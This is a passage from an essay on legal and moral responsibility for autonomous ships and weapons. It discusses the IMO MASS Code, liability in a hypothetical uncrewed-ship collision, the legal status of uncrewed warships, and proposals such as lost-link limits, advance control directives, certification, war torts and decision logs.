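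Leite Neves da Luz describes the danger as a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to run it safely. The term is useful because it draws attention to whoever created the gap. If managers give one master ten ships to save wages, they can be judged for that choice. The IMO's position ensures that every ship has a named master, but it can also make that master what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, unless investigators ask what the master could actually do.

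### A collision and the people behind it

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship meets a tug towing a barge on the high seas at night. The tug shows the correct lights, including white ones in a vertical line, which a sailor would recognize as the sign of a tow. The cargo ship's software relies mainly on radar. It classifies the tug and barge as two separate vessels and steers between them. The ship catches the towline and the tug capsizes, killing two of its crew.

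Two weeks earlier, the software supplier had sent an update that changed how the program grouped radar echoes. The company that runs the operations centre installed it without asking for a new inspection. The master, responsible for four ships, was dealing with a fire alarm on another one. An alert about the tug appeared three minutes before the collision. He pressed the override with one minute left, too late for the ship to turn.

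#### Who pays

Many shipping nations apply a 1910 convention on collisions, under which a ship at fault pays for the damage and two ships at fault share it in proportion to their fault. The United States is not a party but also divides damage by fault. In this case, the cargo ship kept a poor look-out and crossed a tow whose lights were correct, so its owner would almost certainly have to pay. The families would not have to prove which individual was careless, as long as the owner was legally responsible for that person.

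If the tug's lights had been faulty and a court had put 20% of the blame on the tug, its owner would bear 20% of the damage to the tug. Under the 1910 convention, the families could still usually recover full damages from the cargo ship's owner.

The payment may not cover the whole loss, because in many countries shipowners can limit their liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage. They lose this right only if they personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

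Even the owner's liability is uncertain if nobody was careless. The 1910 convention bases liability on fault, so each side bears its own loss when a collision is a pure accident. If the supplier had tested the update thoroughly and no reasonable test would have revealed the error, the families might receive nothing from the cargo ship's owner. If only the supplier was careless, the owner could argue that it is not liable for an independent company's mistakes.

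In an English cargo case in 1961, the House of Lords rejected a similar argument. A repairer's employee had failed to tighten some nuts properly, and seawater ruined the cargo. The court held the shipowner liable even though it had chosen a reputable repairer. The decision was based on the owner's duties under a contract to carry goods, so it does not settle what an owner owes to strangers on a tug.

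During the IMO's talks, one country raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships, under which the owner would pay whether or not anyone was at fault. That would solve the families' problem of getting compensation, but it would not establish who was to blame. Leite Neves da Luz stresses that the MASS Code does not determine civil or criminal liability. Courts may still treat the Code as evidence of what a careful company would do.

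#### Who was at fault

Under the Code, the master was responsible for the cargo ship's safe operation throughout. But it is hard to blame him for attending to a possible fire, as most competent masters would have done. If he did wrong, it was probably in agreeing earlier to supervise four ships. Even that depends on whether he could have refused and on what the company had told him about the workload.

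The operations company has less of an excuse than the supervisor, because it decided how many ships he oversaw and installed the update without an inspection. The Code calls for additional surveys after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's stability. A manager who knew that the update changed how the ship recognised other vessels, and classed it as minor to avoid a delay, would be seriously at fault. If one employee chose the staffing level, another installed the update and a third decided that it was minor, the company would have its own many hands problem.

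The supplier should be easy to identify, because the Code says that software should be traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. Neil Salter, who chairs a group on autonomous ships at a professional body for marine engineers, told Andrews that insurers might try to recover their payments from the writers of the algorithms. He also thought that authorities might stop every ship with the same faulty algorithm until someone corrected it. Macfarlane asked whether the company that combines all the systems should be responsible instead. That would matter here if the update worked well with most radars but not with this ship's. In either case, investigators might trace the error to a company without finding a person who deserves blame for it.

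A classification society is a private organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, often on behalf of the flag state. If its surveyor approved the ship before the software update, the society can say it approved different software. Courts have reached different conclusions about these societies' liability. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo on a ship that sank after the society's surveyor had allowed it to sail with temporary repairs. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the conviction of another society over the *Erika*, a tanker that broke up off Brittany.

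The flag state approved having one master supervise four ships. If it did so without checking the workload, it may have failed in its duty under Article 94. But it owes that duty to other states, so the families could not usually sue over it. It must, however, hold an inquiry when a collision on the high seas kills another country's nationals.

Prosecuting the master could be difficult. Under Article 97 of the convention, after a collision on the high seas, only the flag state and the person's country of nationality may prosecute a master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". If a Filipino master commanded a Panamanian ship from an operations centre in Norway, Norway could not try him for the collision, even though he was working there. It is unclear whether a programmer at the supplier counts as being in the service of the ship. If not, more countries could prosecute the programmer,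 but they would find it much harder to prove a crime.

### Warships without crews

A navy has further reasons to care where its commanders are. Article 29 of the Law of the Sea Convention defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the outward marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. Warships may attack enemies in wartime, stop and search ships, and enforce blockades. In peacetime they are immune from the jurisdiction of other states.

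The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations says that neither a warship's commanding officer nor its crew has to be on board. Cheema and Sarandinaki, two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, defend this view by tracing the definition of a warship to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships. They argue that the requirements for a commander and a crew were meant to ensure state oversight and military discipline, not to put people on board, and that a remote crew can serve that purpose. Other commentators find it difficult to stretch the definition this far, and some want a new legal category for uncrewed craft.

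Cheema and Sarandinaki say that the master of a fully autonomous ship is whoever the state appoints, and that this person answers for any violation of the law, however remote her control. Their argument is persuasive for a ship that officers steer from ashore, but less so for a fully autonomous one. The appointment settles whom the navy will question first, but it does not show that she could have prevented the violation or that she committed a crime. They also observe that people created the ship, set its limits and launched it. That is a better basis for blame, but those people may not include the appointed officer.

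They also favor warship status because it would confirm the state's responsibility for what the ship does. But a state already answers for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, whether they use a ship, a missile or a mine. Warship status can also make it harder for victims to get compensation. If the ship that sank the tug had been a foreign warship, its immunity would have prevented the families from having it seized as security for their claim. They would usually have had to sue in that state's own courts or ask their government to take up the case.

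#### Civilians with an override button

In late 2023, the US Navy sent four uncrewed prototypes, including the *Ranger* and the *Mariner*, to the western Pacific. Operators controlled them from a centre in California and from another ship. According to reports that Cheema and Sarandinaki cite, the *Ranger* and the *Mariner* also carried civilian crews, with orders to observe and interfere only if absolutely necessary. Each vessel reportedly had a large red button that stopped it and returned manual control to the captain within seconds.

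A naval ship under a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, which may refuel and supply warships but may not carry out attacks. Before using such a ship to attack, the Navy would traditionally have to commission it as a warship and replace the civilian master with a commissioned officer. The Navy could reply that an officer ashore was already in command. But Cheema and Sarandinaki think this is harder to argue if a civilian on board can override the officer at any moment, even though the override button makes the ship safer.

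### Vessel or weapon

Cheema and Sarandinaki consider an uncrewed ship a platform for weapons, such as missiles and torpedoes, rather than a weapon itself. That description fits the *Ranger*, which can launch a missile and sail home, but a boat full of explosives that destroys itself by hitting its target is more like a torpedo.

The underwater cases are less clear. Sparrow and Lucas point out that armed underwater craft have much in common with mines, and they describe an autonomous torpedo as a "swimming" mine. They expect navies to spread networks of sensors across the seabed that report targets to a few armed craft waiting nearby. Each craft would work like part of a minefield. But they also expect some uncrewed submarines to perform the full range of a crewed submarine's missions, and it would be odd to call such a submarine a mine just because it has no crew.

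A navy might also label a craft in whatever way suits it. Vessels must show lights and keep a look-out, and Cheema and Sarandinaki note the worry that developers will design craft to avoid these duties. The craft's behaviour is a better test than its owner's label. If it travels among other ships for weeks and then returns to port, those ships need it to follow the collision regulations, whatever it carries.

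The table shows how the legal status changes who is in charge and who answers first for a wrongful death.

| Status | Person in charge | May it attack? | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ship | A master, on board or ashore | No | The owner for compensation, the master for how the ship was run |
| Naval auxiliary | A civilian master | No | The state, then the master |
| Warship | A commissioned officer, who may be ashore in the US view | Yes | The state, then the commanding officer |
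| Weapon | The officer who launches or places it | Yes, as part of that officer's attack | The state, then that officer |

The same commander might be responsible whether the patrol boat is described as a warship or a weapon, but for different failures. If it is a warship, an inquiry can ask why he sent it into a harbour approach when it could not keep a proper look-out, which would have been a failure even if the boat had never fired. If it is a weapon, the inquiry would focus on the attack, including whether the navy had properly reviewed the weapon and taken feasible precautions to spare civilians.

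Treating the boat as a weapon would also invite comparison with the rules on mines. Another treaty of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. It does not cover armed boats, but a state could apply the same principle to a boat that has lost its link. A one-hour limit would not have protected the two fishermen, because the patrol boat fired on them after forty minutes.

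## Proposals for keeping control and fixing responsibility

Some reformers' proposals aim to keep control of autonomous weapons and vessels, some to make responsibility easier to assign, and some to do both. The navy would have had more control over the patrol boat if it had stopped it from firing after a set time without its link. Any limit under forty minutes would have saved the fishermen, because the boat would have been holding fire when their vessel turned towards it. A rule naming the officer who had to answer for the boat would have made responsibility easier to assign, but on its own it would not have stopped the boat from firing.

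### Limits on target, area and duration

A commander who cannot supervise a weapon can still restrict what it may attack, where and for how long. Suppose that two fishing boats a day enter the patrol boat's zone at random times. If the link is down for 12 hours and the boat may fire throughout, the chance that at least one of them enters in that time is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

With a 30-minute limit, the chance is about 4%. The limit also makes responsibility easier to assign, because someone has to set it, and a commander who allowed 12 hours would have to explain why he needed that long.

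A strict limit on one aspect of a weapon's use, such as its targets, may not make up for a loose limit on another, such as how long it searches. Israel's Harpy NG circles an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking only for enemy radars to destroy, but it cannot tell what else is nearby. A mobile radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be next to a school several hours later. At the other extreme, a soldier who fires several homing missiles at a line of tanks he has already identified has clearly chosen the targets, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank.

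The British Brimstone missile falls between these cases. It can search for targets inside an area that an operator has marked out, but it cannot circle and wait, so the operator must already believe there are targets in the area. The first version worked only in this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

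An enemy can plan around a limit. An attacker who learned of the 30-minute rule could jam the link, wait 31 minutes and then approach the harbour. The navy could keep the rule secret or send a crewed boat whenever jamming persisted, but it would have to accept some drawback or risk to keep the fishermen safe.

### Matching control to the weapon

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argue that no single form of human control suits every weapon. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

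1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Level 1 or 2 would apply to every weapon unless states agreed on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule about the weapon's mission, surroundings and abilities. For example, if a gun only shoots down incoming missiles and its surroundings are predictable enough, level 4 would be allowed. Software that learns, or a weapon that can circle for hours, would be a reason for stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the weapon's operating time and area are so limited that people can reliably trace each choice of target to a human.

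To keep both control and responsibility, the scheme would have a human stop the weapon when it goes wrong, decide whether to take a life, and be someone a court can hold responsible.

The patrol boat operates at level 3 while its link works and switches to level 5 when the link fails. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, it would have had to hold fire without a link, and the fishermen would have lived. Even level 3 would have needed an exception, because the boat's targets have people on board and fishermen use the harbour approach. Unlike the Red Cross's two bans, the scheme's default would cover any weapon that states had not discussed.

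The governments that most want such weapons would have to accept that default first, and the Geneva talks give little reason to expect that they will. Checking compliance would also be hard, because the same boat can operate at level 3 or level 5 depending on a few lines of software, which no navy would willingly show to a rival. Their suggestion that level 3 may be enough even against human targets on the high seas is also too permissive. They assume there are no civilians there, but merchant ships cross the high seas in wartime too.

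### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders make the important decisions beforehand for systems that act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay alert. She bases this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would state what a system may do when nobody can intervene.

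To prepare one, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, until people could examine each decision, and speed up an underwater patrol that might otherwise take weeks. The commander would then sign a document that covered:

- the missions and conditions in which the system may operate, and its known weaknesses
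- the commander's aims and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- the records the system must keep.

Uncrewed vessels raise questions unrelated to the use of weapons. They might damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters. A surveillance vessel might come across a stranded boat that it could help only by revealing its position. Devitt wants commanders to take responsibility for what a system fails to do as well as what it does.

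For the patrol boat, the designer's annex would have belonged in the section on weaknesses. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not properly authorised anything, just as a misled patient has not properly consented. A supplier that withheld the annex would therefore have borne more of the blame. If the commander had received it, he could have changed the lost-link rule. The directive could improve both control and responsibility, provided the simulation included a wooden boat.

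Devitt admits that medical directives have helped only some patients, such as some with dementia. There is much evidence that they do not improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few planning conversations cover what actually happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind.

A machine that cannot depart from its directive is not obviously safer. Doctors who carry out a patient's directive can see that circumstances have changed and ask the family, but nobody could do this for the patrol boat. A directive could require the boat to hold fire whenever its software had low confidence in a classification, but that would not have helped if the software had labelled the fishing vessel an attack craft with high confidence. The commander also accepts a risk on behalf of fishermen who never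 agreed to it, whereas the patient accepts a risk to his own body.

### Certifying the system

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people should stop insisting on human control at the moment of attack, when stress and lack of time make mistakes likely. In April 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors.

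Cummings would replace real-time control with two certifications. A senior decision-maker would certify the target's legitimacy and the conditions under which forces could attack it. Industry and the armed forces would certify that the weapon could identify and attack such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against buildings and bridges. In her judgement, weapons that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not meet it in 2019, because an algorithm that recognised a school bus on the road could fail when the bus lay on its side.

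Cummings's other example shows that the first certification can fail. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied coordinates for the wrong building, and the review did not catch the mistake. Cummings says the line of accountability was still quite clear. The agency later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, so it could identify people to punish, but the fault was still spread among several people.

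For the patrol boat, the second certification matters more. Suppose a human crew would mistakenly fire on a fishing vessel once in 1,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the software did better, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Encounters with steel boats in daylight would reveal little about how it handled wooden boats at dusk. Software could also beat people on average and still be much worse at recognising the one kind of boat that fishermen use. A useful certificate would have to list the vessel types and conditions it covered.

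Technology and Society's article concedes that engineers did not know how to predict when such software would make a mistake. Machine vision has improved since 2019, but a better average score would not make individual mistakes predictable. Certification still gives people a chance to keep a bad weapon out of service, and it makes responsibility easier to assign by identifying who vouched for the weapon. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they would have more to lose from a false certificate.

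### An officer who accepts responsibility beforehand

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that someone of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The prestige of the office would compensate them for this burden. An admiral might agree, when she takes up her post, to answer for every patrol boat in the fleet.

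The fishermen's families would then know whom to approach, which would solve part of the many hands problem. But accepting blame does not give a person control. Someone who guarantees a loan must pay if the borrower does not, but does not become a thief if the borrower stole the money. Likewise, the admiral's promise could oblige her to explain the deaths, resign or pay compensation, but it would not make her to blame for them if she had never seen the annex and could not have kept the boat in harbour. The promise could make matters worse if investigators stopped at the admiral and never asked why the supplier's summary left out the annex.

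Taddeo and Blanchard object that responsibility based on rank alone exists in name only and may produce scapegoats. Under their "moral gambit", designers, developers and users would each have to accept responsibility freely, not under orders or as an automatic part of a post. The armed forces would have to give them software they could understand, the weapon's technical history and an assessment of its predictability.

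They rule out the gambit for lethal weapons, because the person who took it would be gambling with other people's lives. The patrol boat is lethal by their definition, since the navy means it to fire on crewed craft, so nobody's acceptance could make its use permissible. For non-lethal weapons, the weak point is the requirement of free choice. An officer who declined might lose the post to a colleague willing to sign. Luck matters too, because two officers could take the same risk with equal care and only one might have to answer for a death.

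Even so, liability can change what people do before anything goes wrong. An officer who expects to lose her career over a wrongful attack has good reason to ask, before she signs, what the software is bad at. Asking the patrol boat's designer that question might have been enough. Naming an officer can lead to better control, but only if she can obtain the answer and refuse to deploy the weapon, as Miller's redesigned roles would allow. She must also believe the penalty is real, which Chomanski doubts in the American case.

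*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* appeals to naval tradition. US Navy captains can lose their command over a collision that happens while they are in bed, as the *Fitzgerald*'s captain did, because they are supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. That is a fair demand on someone who trains the crew and can remove a careless officer, but an admiral has much less influence over a supplier's engineers.

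### Making the state pay

Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, could apply to weapons as well as ships. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, discussed the idea with the Future of Life Institute. Carmakers such as Volvo intended to accept it for their self-driving cars, which gives them a reason to make the cars safe. In war, Asaro said, "you don't really have liability", because the people an armed force wrongly attacks usually cannot sue.

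Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, expects that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks nobody can or should face criminal punishment in those cases, and that the state should be liable for the harm instead. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof compares her proposal to how courts developed tort law in response to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, extends the idea to civilians harmed by lawful attacks, who currently have no individual remedy under international law.

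The fishermen's families would no longer have to prove that the navy had failed to take feasible precautions, only that its boat had killed the two men. The navy would also have a reason to look for the missing annex, since it might recover some of the money from the supplier.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation cannot replace criminal law, which serves the separate purpose of declaring that someone committed a serious wrong. This is a good objection to replacing prosecution with war torts, but Crootof wants to have both. How much the payments would change behaviour is a harder question for her. If the navy paid $500,000 for each civilian death and retraining the software on wooden hulls cost $5 million, a ministry that considered only the money would retrain it only if it expected to prevent at least ten deaths. The payments would also come from taxpayers, so they might have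 little effect on the official who chose the boat unless they came out of that official's budget.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi applies a similar idea to moral responsibility. Under his proposal, everyone whose actions helped cause a harm would be fully responsible for it, whether or not anyone was careless. He aims to make all of them more careful, without deciding whom to punish. The patrol boat's tester would then have a reason to check what the supplier had left out. But the operator, who tried to recall the boat, would be as responsible as someone at the supplier who had hidden a defect. The rule might improve behaviour without settling who was to blame.

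### Records of who knew what

In *It Takes a Village*, Jayanti and Avin (2024) staged a mock British parliamentary inquiry into an invented case in which an autonomous weapon killed a civilian during a mission in Egypt. They asked 18 experts, including specialists in procurement, robotics and military law, what they would need to know to decide who should answer for the death. The experts pointed to decisions throughout the weapon's life, from defining the military need to reporting faults after use. Jayanti and Avin conclude that the debate about meaningful human control focuses too much on the final decision to attack.

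An inquiry therefore needs two kinds of record. The first is the patrol boat's own log, from which investigators could learn when the link failed, how fast the fishing vessel was moving and that the software classified it as an attack craft. The second is a record of which documents reached each person and what that person approved after reading them, which the navy would need to establish that the supplier's summary had left out the annex. With the link down, the last forty minutes of the boat's log existed only on board and would have been lost if the boat had sunk.

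*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. It argues that software can leave more objective records than people under stress, and that these records help to hold a commander to account. The records don't give anyone control over the attack they describe, but they might help to prevent the next one. If the operator had rejected several false alarms about wooden boats on the first evening, an officer who read the log the next morning might have discovered the weakness in time.

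People may also write less down if they expect the record to be used against them. The designer who described the problem with wooden hulls created evidence of what she knew, and a more cautious colleague might have kept quiet. Civil aviation reduces this danger by keeping safety investigations separate from efforts to assign blame. A navy that kept logs mainly to identify culprits would get less honest records. The navy would also own the logs and could refuse to show them to the families or to another government.

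### What has been tried

| Proposal | More control? | Responsibility easier to assign? | Tried or only on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target, area and duration | Yes | Partly; someone must justify the limits | In use, for example in mines and the Harpy NG |
| Control matched to the weapon | Yes | Yes | The full scheme is on paper; Directive 3000.09 also sets different rules for different weapons |
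| Advance control directives | Yes, if the commander learns of the weaknesses | Yes | On paper |
| Certification | Yes, before deployment | Yes, for those who certify | Testing and legal review are in use; the better-than-human standard is on paper |
| Named officer | Only with information and the power to refuse | Yes for who must answer, no for who is to blame | Ships' captains are the model; the moral gambit is on paper |
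| War torts | Indirectly, through incentives | Only for who must pay | On paper |
| Decision logs | Only over later attacks | Yes | In use on many ships and aircraft |

War torts have partial precedents. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan made voluntary payments to some families of civilians they had killed, without admitting liability.

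Long use does not prove that a remedy works. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had been tested, had rules of engagement and had named commanders.
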